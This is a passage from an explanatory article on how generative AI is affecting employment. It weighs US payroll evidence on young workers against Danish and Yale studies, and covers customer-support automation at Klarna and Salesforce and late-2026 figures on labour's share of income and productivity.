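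Other objections are weaker. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, probably partly because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. AI probably explains some of the 19 percent, but nobody has shown how much.

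### Denmark and the Yale tracker

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to government records on individual workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as marketing, IT support and teaching. It compared how earnings and hours changed through December 2024 for workers and workplaces that took up chatbots and for those that did not.

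Most employers in these occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers reported benefits. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version, *Large language models, small labor market effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs and intensive chatbot users. The content of jobs did change, with new tasks such as overseeing AI output. Some users also moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

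In a study first published in October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing across the whole American workforce. Their measure was the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. They found no discernible disruption from AI. The mix had changed only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the change began before ChatGPT.

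These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. Young workers make up less than a tenth of that study's sample, and 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations. A shortfall of 21 for every 100 young workers in those occupations comes to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21). A measure of the whole workforce could easily miss a change that small among the ordinary shifts between occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the Yale study as consistent with their finding of no widespread losses.

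The Danish results are harder to reconcile with the American ones, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at early-career jobs specifically. One explanation is that their records end in December 2024, before capable AI agents arrived, and the American gap has widened since. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior hiring was already falling in 2023 at American firms that adopted AI, so timing can't be the whole explanation.

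The studies also compare different groups. If every employer in an occupation hires fewer graduates because it expects AI to improve, comparing adopters with non-adopters will show no effect, while comparing exposed occupations with others will show one. But comparing occupations also picks up anything else that hurt the exposed ones, such as a general fall in demand for graduates. A Danish study with records through 2026 would be more informative than further argument about the existing studies.

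### Customer support

Customer support is one of the few occupations in which firms have tried to automate whole conversations, but the early evidence was about augmentation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to send them. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by roughly a third, while the most experienced improved little.

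The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, so it passed their expertise on to beginners. The study is often cited as proof that AI helps the least experienced workers most, but it shows this only for a tool that could not send replies by itself.

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, and that customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. The chats the assistant finished alone were automated end to end.

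In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The reversal was only partial, because Klarna kept using its AI assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 human agents.

The two-thirds of chats the assistant handles are probably less than two-thirds of the work, because the chats it can finish are the easy ones. If those took agents 6 minutes each and the remaining third took 21, the average would still be about 11 minutes, but the assistant would have removed only 36 percent of agents' time. There would be fewer agents, and their jobs would be harder, but under Autor and Thompson's theory their pay might rise.

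Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so it had a reason to advertise the cut.

In 2026, customer support tasks, such as answering questions about payments and billing, were common in Claude's API traffic. In March, Anthropic's economists published a measure of exposure that counts tasks Claude is actually doing and gives more weight to automated use. Customer service representatives scored about 70 percent, among the highest of any occupation. The score reflects how much of the job's range of tasks AI has reached, not how many conversations it handles or how many people it has replaced.

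### Labour's share and productivity in late 2026

If substitution were already widespread, it might show up in national figures, and two from late 2026 have drawn attention. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (all income earned from production in the country) in the third quarter, which puts the full-year share on track to be below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

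Models of full automation predict a falling labour share, but a fall has many possible causes. The share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour. If output per hour rises 2.1 percent and pay, measured in the same prices, rises 1 percent, a share of 50 percent drops by about half a point in a year, regardless of why pay grew more slowly. The share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before generative AI. Higher tariffs can also reduce labour's share of gross domestic income without anyone losing a job, because that income includes taxes on imports.

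AI could lower workers' share of income even without replacing any workers. Gross income includes depreciation, and AI chips lose their value quickly. The boom in data centres therefore adds to the part of income that doesn't go to workers, as do chip companies' profits.

The productivity figure is even less informative, because AI might be adding half a point to growth now while something else subtracts as much. Growth of 2.1 percent is about the average since 1947 and at the low end of its range over the past two years. In January, Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or 1 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks Claude fails at. If tasks are complements, the estimate falls to between 0.6 and 0.8. These projections are based on the time people seem to save in conversations, and nobody has measured such an effect in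 the national data.

Higher productivity also wouldn't show whether AI is augmenting experts or replacing them, because output per hour doubles both when ten analysts write twice as many reports and when five write as many as ten did before.

The payroll data suggest that the direct effect on labour's share is still small. Labour's share would be about 0.6 points lower (1.2 percent of 49.6) if AI caused the entire gap for young workers, none of the missing workers found another job, all of them would have earned average pay, and total income were unchanged. Young workers earn less than average and many will have found other work, so the actual effect is probably much smaller.
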